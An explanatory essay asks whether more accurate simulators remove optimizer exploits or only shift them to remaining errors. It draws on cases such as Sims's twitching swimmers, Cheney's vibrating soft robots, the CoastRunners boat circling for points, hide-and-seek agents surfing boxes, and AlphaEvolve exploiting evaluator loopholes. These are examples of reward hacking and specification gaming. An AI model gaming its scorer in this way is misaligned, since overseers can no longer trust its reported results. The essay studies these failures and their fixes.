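# Does a more accurate simulator reduce optimizer exploits or only move them?

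## What simulators get wrong and what counts as an exploit

Evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning are both optimizers, meaning that they generate candidates, score them and keep what scores well. An evolutionary algorithm copies and mutates the better designs of each generation. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy, the rule by which a robot or game player picks its next action, toward actions that have earned more reward. Either method may need many thousands of trials, far more than engineers can easily run on a physical machine, so they usually score the candidates in a simulator, a program that predicts how a physical system or game world behaves.

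Some of a simulator's predictions are wrong, and optimizers often find candidates whose high scores depend on those errors. Such a candidate is a simulator exploit. An obvious remedy is to raise the simulator's fidelity, meaning how closely its predictions match the real system over a stated range of conditions. Engineers disagree about how much this helps. Better physics might remove the exploits, or it might take more computing time and still leave subtler exploits that depend on the remaining errors.

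Hardly anyone proposes to do without simulators. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020), a collection of first-hand anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and virtual creatures, notes that a physics simulation often runs much faster than real time, so evolution can run for more generations. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, adds the advantages of cost, safety and repeatability. A simulated robot can fall without breaking anything, and current simulators can run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors.

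### One step of a physics engine

The physics engine is the part of a simulator that computes motion. It advances in short intervals of simulated time, called integration steps, and does much the same work in each. It adds up the forces on every body (gravity, motor torque, friction, drag) and works out the resulting accelerations. Then it updates the motion. In the simplest scheme, Euler's method, with a step of length h, the rule for a single body is:

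new velocity = old velocity + h × force / mass

new position = old position + h × velocity

This treats the force as constant during the step. A real force changes during that time, so every step adds a small error, which is larger when the step is longer or the motion faster. The engine also checks which bodies touch or overlap, and a contact model computes the forces that push them apart and resist sliding. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) audits several robot benchmarks and reports steps of 4 milliseconds in RoboTwin and 2 milliseconds in two others. At 4 milliseconds, a ten-second trial takes 2,500 steps.

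Engines resolve contact differently. MuJoCo, a widely used engine, treats contact as slightly soft and removes an overlap over several steps. PhysX, the other main engine in the benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues audited, treats contact as hard and separates the bodies within a single step, up to a speed limit that the user can set. The choice matters because separating bodies quickly can require high speeds. For example, two bodies that overlap by 20 millimeters and have 4 milliseconds to separate must part at 5 meters per second.

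### Where the errors come from

Aljalbout and colleagues sort the errors in simulated motion by origin. Some come from the model's assumptions. Most robot simulators treat limbs as rigid and joints as ideal, although real limbs bend and real joints have play. Simulated motors usually deliver full torque instantly, while real motors lag and weaken as the battery drains. Other errors come from inaccurate parameters, since mass, friction and inertia are hard to measure and drift with use. Numerical integration also adds error, as does contact, because engines replace the deformation of real surfaces with point contacts, simplified friction laws and stiff springs, and replace detailed shapes with crude ones. Models often omit other effects, such as wear and heat. The review also lists gaps in sensing, motor control and communication, which can spoil a design even when the mechanics are right.

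These errors need different fixes. Shorter time steps or a better integration scheme reduce integration error but take more computing time. Better measurements make the parameters more accurate. Neither fix helps if the model treats a leg as rigid when it actually bends, because someone has to write different equations for the leg.

Zhou and colleagues traced a contact error in a RoboTwin task to a fixed threshold in PhysX's collision detection, which handled small pieces of the basket's thin wall incorrectly. In the task, a policy called LingBot-VA lowers a can into a basket and lets go. Within one step, the can's speed jumps from 0.2 to 22 meters per second with no part of the robot touching it, and the can flies out. Over 99 such events, the engine reported a median overlap of 21.5 millimeters between can and basket. In the traced episodes, the pieces it had reported as overlapping were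 actually a median of 15 millimeters apart. PhysX ejected the can by correcting this nonexistent overlap in a single step.

Zhou and colleagues placed the can in the basket at 300 resting poses, without a robot. In PhysX, the can flew out in 91% of them, at a typical speed of 8.8 meters per second. Raising the solver's iteration counts normally gives a more exact solution, but here it raised the exit speed to 16.8 meters per second, presumably because the solver enforced a false contact more strictly. In MuJoCo, at its default settings, the can flew out in 5% of the poses.

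An error becomes an exploit when a candidate's high score depends on it. This one was not yet an exploit, because it lowered the policy's score. LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes with a smaller threshold, against 89 with the old one. But an optimizer rewarded for throwing cans might well have kept that launch.

### The reality gap and the performance gap

Aljalbout and colleagues separate two quantities that people often run together. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated system and the real one. For motion, they define it as an average, over the states and actions that occur in the real system, of the distance between the simulator's prediction of the next state and what really follows. The performance gap concerns one policy π:

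performance gap = | score of π in the simulator − score of π in reality |

A simulator's reality gap can be large but harmless, for example when the friction value is wrong for a surface that the robot never touches. Even a small gap can matter if it affects the part of the task where a policy gets its reward. Aljalbout and colleagues conclude that eliminating the reality gap is neither practical nor necessary, and that the performance gap matters more.

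The reality gap and the performance gap also call for different measurements. One common measure of the reality gap is the replay error. Engineers replay a real robot's recorded actions in the simulator and average the distance between the real and simulated tracks. This error is easy to compute, but it covers only recorded motions. To measure the performance gap of a newly optimized design, an engineer has to build or run it.

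### Creatures that fell over

Some disappointing designs win because of how they are scored, not because the physics is wrong. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks driving the joints. He scored movement on land by each creature's average ground velocity over ten simulated seconds. Lehman and colleagues, including Sims, report that the early runs produced tall, rigid bodies that toppled over, some of them somersaulting to travel further. When a pole of height L tips over about its foot, its midpoint moves sideways by L/2 without any effort from its joints, so the score favored tall bodies.

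A real tower of blocks would fall in the same way, so a simulator with perfect contact physics and infinitely short time steps would have given the toppling creature much the same score. The creature is an objective exploit, a candidate that scores well under correct physics but does not do what the designer wanted. Sims fixed the problem without changing the physics, by giving each creature time at the start of the trial to collapse and use up its potential energy before scoring began.

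Peter Krcah, who later bred jumping creatures on a different simulation platform, met the same trouble twice, because changing the definition of the score replaced one loophole with another. Krcah first scored the greatest height that a creature's center of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimeters tall that jumped about 7 centimeters, but some produced a static tower, which had a high center of gravity and never moved. Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had started out lowest. Some of the new winners were extremely tall, with a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole, and scored nearly ten times better. The creature kicked its foot off the ground, fell head first and swung the foot, which still counted as the lowest block, high into the air. A score that followed whichever block was lowest at each moment would have given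 this creature almost nothing, since its head was on the ground by then.

A rough way to separate the two kinds of exploit is to score the candidate again under correct physics. Sims's swimming creatures, which gained speed from integration errors by twitching small body parts, would lose their advantage, while the falling ones would keep theirs. The test also works for games. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the collection by Lehman and colleagues, describes a boat in the racing game CoastRunners that circled a lagoon, hitting targets as they reappeared, and outscored human players by about 20% without finishing the race. The score came from the game itself, so there was no simulator to improve. The paper also describes a controller that Ha and Schmidhuber trained inside a neural network that had learned to imitate the game Doom. The controller found ways of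 moving that kept the imitation monsters from ever firing, which is a simulator exploit because the monsters in the actual game do fire.

Dharna and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction, between a flawed reward and a flawed environment, and note that each usually needs its own fix. They also call the boundary fuzzy, and a hide-and-seek game that Baker and colleagues built in MuJoCo shows why. The hiders pushed ramps into a corner at a particular angle until the ramps passed through the wall, which is a plain contact error. The seekers surfed on boxes over the hiders' walls, because agents could apply a force to themselves even when they weren't on the ground. That force is a modeling error if the game was meant to represent physical bodies, but if the game as coded was the real target, the seekers only used a rule that the designers regretted. Calling something a simulator exploit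 therefore requires stating which system the simulator was supposed to match.

### What it would mean to reduce exploits

"Reduce" can refer to at least three measurements. The most direct is the overestimate, which is the simulated score of the chosen candidate minus its real score. It is the performance gap with its sign kept, so it shows whether the simulator scored the candidate too high or too low.

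Some overestimate is to be expected even from a simulator with no systematic slant. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, give a formal version. They treat the unknown parameters of the real system, such as masses and friction, as random draws, and let an optimizer train on n of them. Write J(θ) for the true average score of policy θ and Ĵ(θ) for its average over the n draws. Their "simulation optimization bias" is

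E[ max Ĵ(θ) ] − max J(θ) ≥ 0

The inequality holds even when the errors in Ĵ average out to zero for every policy, because taking the maximum favors policies that the simulator overestimates. Suppose two policies are equally good, and the simulator misjudges each by +1 or −1 with equal chance. The higher-scoring one has an error of +1 three times in four, so its score is too high by 0.5 on average. With ten such policies, the average overestimate rises to 0.998, even though the simulator is just as accurate.

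Muratore and colleagues distinguish this bias from the optimality gap, which is how far the chosen policy falls short of the best available one. On average, the overestimate is the sum of the two. The same overestimate can therefore occur with a design that is nearly as good as the best available, or with a poor design that was chosen over a much better one. The proof covers errors that average out over the draws, but not an error common to all of them, such as a leg wrongly modelled as rigid. Such an error can also lower scores, as the flying can did.

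The real performance of the chosen design also needs to be measured, because the overestimate can shrink while the design gets worse. A robot that stands still both in the simulator and on the floor has no overestimate at all. Or suppose a walking robot covers 10 meters in the simulator and 4 on the floor. After a repair to the contact model, the search returns a new design that covers 7 meters in the simulator and 3 on the floor. The overestimate has fallen from 6 meters to 4, but the robot walks 1 meter less on the floor.

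*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) shows that a simulator can become better at prediction and still produce policies that fail. The simulator was a neural network that predicts the next state of a four-legged robot, the ANYmal D. Policies trained inside the released version could walk. Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of it on data from a separate physics model of the robot, built in MuJoCo. All 18 then predicted that model's physics better, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed when tested in it. The test covered only one gait on flat ground and used no hardware. The improvement in prediction also may not have lasted long enough to help the policies, because eight steps are only 0.16 seconds and the policies trained on imagined runs of 100 steps. Elsewhere in the audit, models trained only to predict the next step were more accurate one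 step ahead but had 2.6 times the error after two seconds, so a claim that one simulator is more accurate than another needs to specify how far ahead it predicts.

The mismatch can occur in other systems too. *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (2025) notes that for systems with random behavior, a simulator that predicts more accurately does not necessarily produce a policy that performs better in reality, and it proposes tuning the simulator directly for that performance. Aljalbout and colleagues also cite experiments in which a model fitted closely around high-scoring behavior worked better for control than one fitted evenly everywhere.

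The remaining measurement is which kinds of exploit the optimizer still finds. Engineers notice these first, because a creature vibrating across the floor is hard to miss, but they are a poor guide to the other measurements. A repair can remove a whole family of tricks that added little to the overestimate and leave one subtle trick that accounts for most of it. Exploits have therefore moved only if the optimizer comes to depend on a different error after the repair and the overestimate does not shrink in proportion to the improvement in the simulator; a new trick alone is not enough. If prediction error halves and the overestimate falls only from 6 to 5.5, exploits have mostly moved. If the overestimate falls to 3 or below and the real design is no worse, the repair has reduced them, even if some odd behavior remains.

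Engineers who favor more accurate simulation think exploits are ordinary faults that sound physics, small integration steps and prompt fixes can remove. Others expect an optimizer to come to depend on whatever error is left, so that each gain in accuracy helps less than expected. A third group thinks designers should model only what the behavior needs and make everything else too unreliable to be worth exploiting.

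## The case that better simulation removes exploits

The argument for better simulation is that an optimizer cannot use an error that has been fixed. On this view, an exploit is useful because it helps the engineer find a fault to repair. After the repair, the engineer runs the search again, and the next winner has to move in a way that the physics allows.

### Swimmers and jumpers

The usual example is Karl Sims's work. Lehman and colleagues report that his simulator at first used Euler's method, and some swimming creatures evolved to exploit its errors by twitching small body parts quickly. The twitching gave them energy that no muscle had supplied, so they moved through the water at unrealistic speeds. Jumping creatures exploited a fault in the collision code. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way, the simulator threw it into the air.

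Sims repaired both faults, and evolution then found ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. Some later swimmers paddled with flippers or wagged a tail, and others swam like snakes. On land, creatures crept like inchworms or hopped. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) shows the results on film and points to outtakes in which creatures found unexpected ways to cheat.

In 1994 Sims warned that creatures must evolve in reasonably accurate physics, because evolution is bound to find any bug that leaks energy and will even use rounding errors. He found the idea of leaving the debugging to evolution amusing but not very practical. By then his simulator used a fourth-order Runge-Kutta method, which samples the forces several times within each step, and it adjusted the length of the steps based on an estimate of its own error. It typically took between 30 and 150 steps per simulated second,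 so Sims did not need extremely short steps to get believable swimming.

This is good evidence that a repair can end a whole family of tricks. It doesn't show how far the overestimate fell, because Sims had no physical creatures to measure. The later swimmers were also legitimate only under the physics that Sims meant to simulate, which treated water as a force resisting each moving surface. The water itself never moved, so a paddle that swept through the same spot repeatedly met full resistance every time. In a real pool, it would meet water that was already flowing. Some of the published swimmers may have gained from this simplification, and a better integration method would not have removed it.

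### Where the free energy came from

A weight on a spring shows how twitching could pay, and why some repairs work better than others. Let x be the weight's distance from its resting point, v its velocity and w its frequency in radians per second. (At w = 10 the weight swings back and forth about 1.6 times a second.) The spring accelerates the weight by −w²x, and its energy per unit of mass is

E = ½(v² + w²x²)

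Without friction, a real spring keeps this energy constant. Euler's method comes in two versions, which differ in the velocity that they use to move the weight. Explicit Euler uses the velocity from the start of the step:

new v = v − hw²x

new x = x + hv

Putting these into the formula for energy produces two cross terms, −2hw²xv and +2hw²xv, which cancel. What remains is

new E = (1 + h²w²) × E

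Every step adds energy, however the weight is moving. At w = 10 and a step of h = 0.01 seconds, each step multiplies the energy by 1.01, so the 100 steps in one second multiply it by about 2.70. Cutting the step to 0.001 seconds reduces the one-second factor to about 1.11.

That repair assumes that the design stays the same. The square of a spring's frequency, w, is its stiffness divided by the mass it moves. If an optimizer makes a limb ten times lighter without changing the joint's stiffness, w rises from 10 to about 31.6, and the energy growth factor returns to about 2.72. This may be why Sims's swimmers twitched small parts. Over T seconds, the energy grows by a factor of about e^(hw²T), so making the step h ten times shorter no longer helps once the motion is about three times faster.

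Semi-implicit Euler is a different repair. It computes the new velocity first and then uses that velocity, instead of the old one, to move the weight:

new v = v − hw²x

new x = x + h × (new v)

This takes no extra computing. Energy still wobbles from step to step, but the quantity

Q = v² + w²x² − hw²xv

comes out exactly the same after every step, as one can check by substitution. The last term of Q is never larger than hw/2 times the sum of the first two, which is twice the energy. If hw is below 2, a constant Q therefore keeps the energy between fixed limits forever. It can never exceed its starting value by more than a factor of (2 + hw)/(2 − hw). If hw is above 2 the limits disappear and the energy can grow explosively.

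The table shows how many times the starting energy each method can produce.

| Step h (seconds) | Frequency w | Explicit Euler after 1 second | Explicit Euler after 10 seconds | Semi-implicit Euler after any time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 2.70 | about 21,000 | at most 1.11 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 1.11 | 2.72 | at most 1.01 |
| 0.001 | 31.6 | 2.72 | about 22,000 | at most 1.03 |

Shortening the time step reduces the error for any given design. It also reduces the exploit if the search can't reach faster designs, for instance because the engineer has set a minimum mass and a maximum joint stiffness. Without such limits, the optimizer can find lighter, faster limbs that bring back the same advantage. Semi-implicit Euler removes exploits that build up energy step by step, at every frequency below 2/h, where h is the time step. With h = 0.001 seconds, that limit is 2,000 radians per second,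 or more than 300 swings a second. An engineer can keep the search below the limit by restricting the designs, or let the simulator shorten its steps when motion gets fast. But a rule that sets the step automatically must also be sound, because Cheney's vibrating robots later won by exploiting one.

More accurate methods strengthen the case. The classic fourth-order Runge-Kutta method computes the forces four times per step. At hw = 0.1, it removes about one part in 72 million of the spring's energy per step, while explicit Euler adds one part in 100. Because the error removes energy, a creature can't gain energy from it by twitching. Computing the forces four times per step therefore reduces the energy error far more than cutting explicit Euler's step tenfold.

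Drag also helps. If the water gives the weight an acceleration of −cv, explicit Euler adds energy only when hw² is larger than c. With c = 1 per second and h = 0.001, a twitching limb gains energy only above w = 31.6. At that frequency, the limb would still score too well because a real one would lose energy, but it could no longer accelerate on numerical error alone.

The proof for semi-implicit Euler covers a spring whose force changes smoothly, but contact forces switch on and off abruptly. No integration method would have fixed the fault behind Sims's jumpers, which needed a separate repair in the collision code.

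### Exact scoring in mathematics

Mathematics offers a cleaner test of the same idea, because a mathematical object has a correct score that can be found without building a robot. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve is an evolutionary system in which a language model mutates programs and an evaluator scores what they produce. The evaluator does the job that a simulator does for a robot, and like a simulator, it is often approximate so that it can run faster.

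Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which the system used loopholes in the scoring instead of solving the problem. One common cause was that the evaluator checked only selected points for a condition that has to hold everywhere, such as a function never going below zero.

The clearest case was the first problem they tried, which concerns how much a function must overlap with shifted copies of itself. For each shift t between 0 and 1, one multiplies f(x) by f(x + t) and integrates. The aim is to make the smallest of these integrals as large as possible relative to the square of the function's total size. Earlier proofs had shown that this ratio cannot exceed 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one that exploited the numerical integration and scored impossibly high. A computer estimates an integral from the function's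 values at a finite number of points, so a function that is 1 at exactly those points and 0 everywhere else has a true integral of zero but an estimated integral well above zero.

Adding more points would be like shortening the time step, and the optimizer could respond with a more irregular function. Georgiev and colleagues instead recommend searching only among bounded step functions, which are constant on intervals of a fixed width. The calculation can be exact for these functions because the overlap changes linearly between a finite number of shifts, so its minimum must lie at one of them. The optimizer then can't exploit unchecked behavior between sample points.

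They proposed this repair for the original problem but did not run it there. On closely related problems in the same group, though, the step-function search improved every earlier bound they tried to beat. For one problem, it raised a lower bound from 0.889 to 0.961 with a function of 50,000 steps. The restriction to step functions also loses little in principle, because they can approximate any integrable function as closely as needed.

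For other problems, they made the arithmetic exact. One task was to find the last point at which a function changes sign. A fast evaluator used floating-point numbers, which round every result to a limited number of digits, and it was open to exploits. A slower evaluator used exact fractions and was more reliable. In a related problem about packing spheres, they needed extended precision and exact fractions to build a usable evaluator.

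Approximate scores can also be safe if someone has proved a limit on their error. AlphaEvolve looked for ways to place equal spheres in 11 dimensions so that they all touch a central one without overlapping. The evaluator added up the overlaps in floating-point numbers. Once the total fell below about 10⁻²⁰, a simple mathematical argument could turn the arrangement into an exact one. This raised the largest known number of spheres from 592 to 593.

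A scorer can even keep some of its error, as long as the error can only lower the score. In a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, AlphaEvolve proposed paths through a corridor with two bends, and the evaluator worked out the largest object that could follow each path. Standard geometry libraries accumulated errors over thousands of intersections and often broke down. Georgiev and colleagues therefore divided space into small cells and counted only those that verifiably stayed inside the corridor throughout, so no path could score above its true value. The best object has a volume of at least 1.81 by this count, roughly 0.03 below the 1.84 they estimate as its real volume. Earlier candidates had estimated volumes of about 1.74 and 1.77.

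Part of this carries over to physics. Once an engineer has chosen the equations of motion, better numerical methods can reduce the error in solving them below any tolerance that matters. But the equations themselves can also be inaccurate. Nobody has an exact law for how a rubber foot grips a dusty floor, so friction has no equivalent of exact fractions, and engineers can only reduce the error in their friction model by taking measurements and revising it.

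### A ceiling on the overestimate

For errors that engineers can reduce but not eliminate, there is a mathematical guarantee. Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *PolySim*, derive it on the way to an argument for training in several simulators at once, but it applies to a single simulator too. For any policy,

performance gap ≤ γ/(1 − γ) × L × Δ

The score is the sum of a policy's rewards, with a reward t steps ahead weighted by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Δ is the simulator's worst one-step error, the largest distance between the predicted and actual next states over all states and actions. If the system is partly random, Δ compares the predicted and real distributions of outcomes. L is a smoothness constant that limits how much the real score still to come can change when the robot's state shifts by one unit of distance.

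At each step, the simulator puts the robot at most Δ away from where it should be. That displacement changes the rest of the score by at most L × Δ, weighted by γ because the change begins one step later. The same error can occur at the next step with weight γ², then γ³ and so on, and these weights add up to γ/(1 − γ).

Suppose that γ is 0.99 and a robot can earn up to 1 point per step, so a perfect score is 100. If shifting the robot by 1 centimeter changes its remaining score by at most 2 points, and the simulator never misplaces the robot by more than 0.1 centimeters in a step, the bound is 99 × 2 × 0.1, or about 20 points. The bound holds for every policy, so even a very thorough optimizer can't find one whose score the simulator overestimates by more than 20 points.

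The bound also limits the loss in real performance. If every policy's simulated score is within B points of its real one, the policy with the highest simulated score is at most 2B points worse in reality than the best policy available, because the simulator can overrate the winner by at most B and underrate the best policy by at most B. As Δ approaches zero, so do the overestimate and the loss. This is the strongest support for the view that better simulation removes exploits.

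Applying the bound to a real robot is much harder, because it requires the worst error, and the replay error is only an average over recorded motions. The largest error in those recordings may be far smaller than the largest error anywhere, and positions, speeds and motor commands vary continuously, so engineers can't test every combination. For example, an engineer who had tested RoboTwin only with cans in the open would have missed the false collision with the basket and greatly underestimated Δ.

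The smoothness constant L can also be enormous, because a difference of a millimeter can determine whether a robot balanced on the edge of a step stays up or falls. The same L has to hold for every policy the optimizer might try. With a realistic L, the bound can easily exceed the highest possible score, in which case it rules out nothing.

Reducing the bound also doesn't guarantee a smaller overestimate. If the bound is 100 points and the chosen policy's overestimate is 6, halving the worst error reduces the bound to 50, but the overestimate can stay at 6. Exploits have to shrink once the bound is close to the actual overestimate. Until then, a simulator can improve a great deal while the optimizer moves from one error to another.

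### Better images and physics for robot arms

A large experiment with real robots seems to support this case, though it does not settle it. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language-action models entirely in simulation and then tested them on a physical robot. These models turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The five tasks, which included stacking bowls and placing a cup on a coaster, were simulated in RoboTwin 2.0, and the study included more than 10,000 real trials.

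The models succeeded more often on the real robot when their training images were more realistic. Most of the gain came from moving to ray tracing, which follows the paths of light through a scene, and refining the ray tracing added little. More realistic physics also helped, but less than more realistic images. Jin and colleagues conclude that higher fidelity improves transfer to the real world, with diminishing returns.

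However, these models could hardly have exploited the simulator. They learned by copying the movements in 100 demonstrations per task as closely as possible, and training never rewarded them for a high score in the simulator. A physics error could spoil the demonstrations, but the models had no incentive to search for errors that would raise their scores. The result supports better simulation as a source of training data but provides almost no evidence about exploits.

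The physics comparison was also very coarse. For the unrealistic version, which was meant as a stress test, Jin and colleagues lowered gravity from 9.81 to 0.05 meters per second squared and friction from 0.5 to 0.001, and made objects bouncier. The comparison shows that physics close to reality is better than physics with almost no gravity or friction, but it provides little evidence about how much it helps to make an already reasonable contact model more accurate.

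In a separate part of the study that does involve optimization, Jin and colleagues took models trained on demonstrations and trained them further with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for completing tasks in the simulator. Average success rose from 5.6% to 33.4% on the real robot, and from 18.4% to 53.4% in simulated tests with unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting and objects. The gap between the two averages therefore grew from about 13 percentage points to 20, but the real success rate rose from 30% of the simulated rate to 63%. Varying the simulated scenes during reinforcement learning raised the real average to 42.8% and the simulated average to 70.8%, which widened the gap to 28 points and left the ratio at about 60%.

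Optimizing against an imperfect simulator produced large real gains, as advocates of better simulation would expect, but also a larger overestimate. Jin and colleagues did not repeat the reinforcement learning at different levels of physical accuracy, so we can't tell from these figures whether better contact physics would have narrowed the gap between simulated and real success rates. The gap was widest in the task of hitting a block with a hammer, where the best models succeeded in 72% of simulated tests and 16% of real ones. The optimizer may have learned to use an error in the simulated contact between hammer and block. The cameras are an equally plausible cause, because models trained only on demonstrations never completed this task on the real robot when the table was cluttered.

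## The case that exploits move to the errors that remain

Fixing one simulator error leaves the others in place, and the next search may find a candidate that depends on one of them. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, accept that better simulators help up to a point, but argue that no simulator is perfect and that nothing steers an optimizer away from a badly modelled effect that raises scores. Engineers who design a robot by hand usually have a sense of what their simulator gets wrong and avoid relying on it, whereas an optimizer selects on the score alone.

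The conclusion that exploits will move depends on two more premises. First, the search must be able to reach candidates that use the remaining errors. Second, after engineers remove the error that raises a candidate's score the most, the next largest must still raise it.

### Where the argument can fail

Simulators of physical systems will almost certainly always have some error. Mouret and colleagues note that complex simulators are slow, and that simulating a fluid can take longer than watching the real one. In *20 Years of Reality Gap*, Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis (2017) report trying three physics engines over the years. None was notably more accurate than the others, and all of them led to trouble on real robots. This doesn't show that accuracy is useless, because the three were similar rigid-body engines, and the paper also says that more accuracy is always better. In mathematics, some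 error doesn't always remain. When AlphaEvolve's evaluator used exact fractions, there was no rounding error to exploit.

An error also has to pay. Write J(x) for the real score of a design x and e(x) for the simulator's error, so that the simulated score is J(x) + e(x). The design beats the best real one, x*, only if

e(x) − e(x*) > J(x*) − J(x)

For an exploit to win, the error must add more to the score than the design gives up in real performance. If the best walker covers 10 meters and the simulator scores it correctly, a robot that only vibrates on the spot needs an error worth more than 10 meters. The false contact that threw LingBot-VA's can out of the basket only lowered scores, so an optimizer would have selected against it. But a design can benefit from some errors without giving up any real performance. If the simulated floor grips slightly better than the real one, a good walker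 can use the extra grip, so even a small error of this kind can affect which design wins.

Engineers can also change what the optimizer is rewarded for. Mouret and colleagues propose scoring each candidate on both its simulated performance and how well the simulator is likely to match reality for that candidate.

Limiting a search can keep it from reaching an error, as restricting AlphaEvolve to step functions did. But a small search space is not always safe. The four-legged robot that Mouret and colleagues studied had only two adjustable numbers, yet some settings scored well only in the simulator.

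The premise about the next best error is the least secure. Suppose the best walker that exploits no error covers 10 meters both in the simulator and on the floor. One exploit scores 30 meters in the simulator but covers 2 on the floor, and another scores 18 but covers 3. Repairing the first error reduces the overestimate from 28 meters to 15. Repairing the second as well reduces it to zero, because the walker that exploits no error now scores highest. But if the second exploit had scored 29 meters and covered 1, the first repair would have left the overestimate at 28. The argument shows that exploits can move after a repair, but whether the remaining errors inflate scores nearly as much as the old ones depends on the simulator and the search.

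### Cheney's vibrating robots

One well-known exploit took advantage of a rule for saving computing time. In *Unshackling Evolution* (2013), Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues evolved soft robots built from small cubic cells, usually on a 10 × 10 × 10 grid. Two of the four materials acted as muscle, swelling and shrinking in opposite phases, and the other two were soft and hard support. Each run bred 30 robots per generation for 1,000 generations and scored them by how far they moved in ten muscle cycles.

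According to Lehman and colleagues, the simulator used shorter time steps for bodies with more cells because it estimated that they were less stable. Evolution then produced robots with only a few cells, which received long steps. Their bottom cells could sink into the ground between steps, before the simulator detected a collision. The physics engine corrected this by pushing them up, which added energy that no muscle had supplied. The robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground.

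*Dynamic Simulation of Soft Heterogeneous Objects* (Hiller and Lipson, 2012) describes the simulator, which used semi-implicit Euler integration. This method limits a spring's energy, but the limit does not extend to contact. The floor pushed on a cell like a spring, but only while the cell was below the surface, so a bounce could add energy.

For example, suppose a cell reaches the surface at 1 meter per second, just as a 0.01-second step begins. At the end of the step it is 1 centimeter deep, and the floor has not yet slowed it. If the floor accelerates the cell upward at 300 meters per second squared at that depth, the next step adds 3 meters per second of upward velocity. The cell leaves the ground at 2 meters per second, with four times the kinetic energy it had on arrival. A cell that arrives at a different moment within the step can lose energy instead, but selection favors bodies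 that time their contacts to gain energy.

Without gravity or damping, one bounce can multiply the energy by at most

1 / (1 − h²w²/4)

Here h is the time step and w is the frequency, in radians per second, at which the cell would bob on the floor's spring. The formula holds for hw below 2. In the example, hw is about 1.73, so the limit is 4. With a step ten times shorter, the limit is less than 1.01.

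Hiller and Lipson's paper chooses the step by a different rule than the one in the anecdote. It calculates the highest natural frequency of any connection between cells from stiffness and mass, then keeps hw, the step multiplied by that frequency, below about 0.16. The simulator made the floor as stiff as the cell touching it, so a bounce under this rule could add only about 0.6% to the energy. The exploit therefore probably depended on a version of the rule based on the number of cells. That number is only loosely related to the size of the error, so evolution could shrink the body to get a longer step even though the motion still needed a short one. This partly supports better simulation, because a rule based on hw would have been much harder to exploit.

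Hiller and Lipson knew that cells could sink into the floor. A stiffer floor would have required shorter time steps, so they accepted significant sinking in some cases because the overall behavior still looked right. That was reasonable for typical bodies, but evolution favored the unusual bodies for which the sinking mattered most.

Lehman and colleagues report that the researchers patched the simulator by increasing the damping on contact with the ground, raising the minimum body size and adjusting the time-step calculation to reduce sinking. The new calculation dealt with the source of the free energy, and the damping absorbed some of what remained. Raising the minimum size excluded the bodies that had used the error, along with any small robots that might have moved legitimately, but didn't make the physics more accurate.

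Sims and Cheney used different simulators and different kinds of creature, so their cases don't show that repairing the integration method moved exploits to the floor. The carbon-cluster case is closer to an example of exploits moving, because physicists patched an energy model and the evolved solutions then violated a different physical law. For the soft robots, Lehman and colleagues report no further exploit after the patches and no measurements of how far the overestimate fell.

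### Scoring candidates in reality

If every simulator has errors, engineers could score candidates on the real system instead. Howard (2019) writes that guaranteeing performance in reality requires evolving candidates there, but that few people have tried this with flying robots because trial-and-error search is difficult to run on hardware. Evolving on hardware also doesn't guarantee performance outside the test.

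In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) evolved a circuit directly on a chip whose logic cells and wiring can be changed by software. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using only 100 cells and no clock. The task was hard because each cell responds in a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat. Thompson tested 50 candidates per generation, loading them onto the chip one at a time. Each received five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and its score was the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts.

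Thompson then held the outputs of cells constant to find out which ones mattered. Some cells had no wired path to the circuit's output, yet the circuit worked less well without them. Thompson suggests that they acted through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. Lehman and colleagues add that the circuit worked only at the temperature of the laboratory and depended on manufacturing peculiarities of that chip.

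Thompson tested the circuit on only one chip and over a narrow range of temperatures. Its score was correct for those conditions, but much too high if the goal was a circuit for any chip of the same model in any ordinary room. No simulator was involved, so the circuit was not a simulator exploit. It wasn't clearly an objective exploit either, since Thompson wanted evolution to make free use of the silicon's physical behavior.

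The failure is therefore better described as testing under too few of the conditions in which the circuit would be used. A perfect simulation of the same chip at the same temperature would have selected the same kind of circuit. Thompson varied the order of the tones at every test, so the circuit could not depend on the order. Testing each candidate on several chips at several temperatures would have made it less likely to depend on a particular chip or temperature. The case supports the broader idea that optimizers use whatever stays constant during scoring, but the remedy is more varied tests rather than more accurate physics.

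Thompson's experiment also produced a more ordinary exploit of the measuring equipment. An electronic integrator added up the output voltage during each tone, and its readings for the two tones differed by about 0.7% even when a circuit just copied its input to its output. Under the original scoring formula, that difference raised the scores of these useless circuits enough for evolution to get stuck on them. Thompson rescaled the readings so that copying the input scored zero. Testing circuits on a real chip had removed the errors of a simulated one, but the score still depended on an instrument that had errors.

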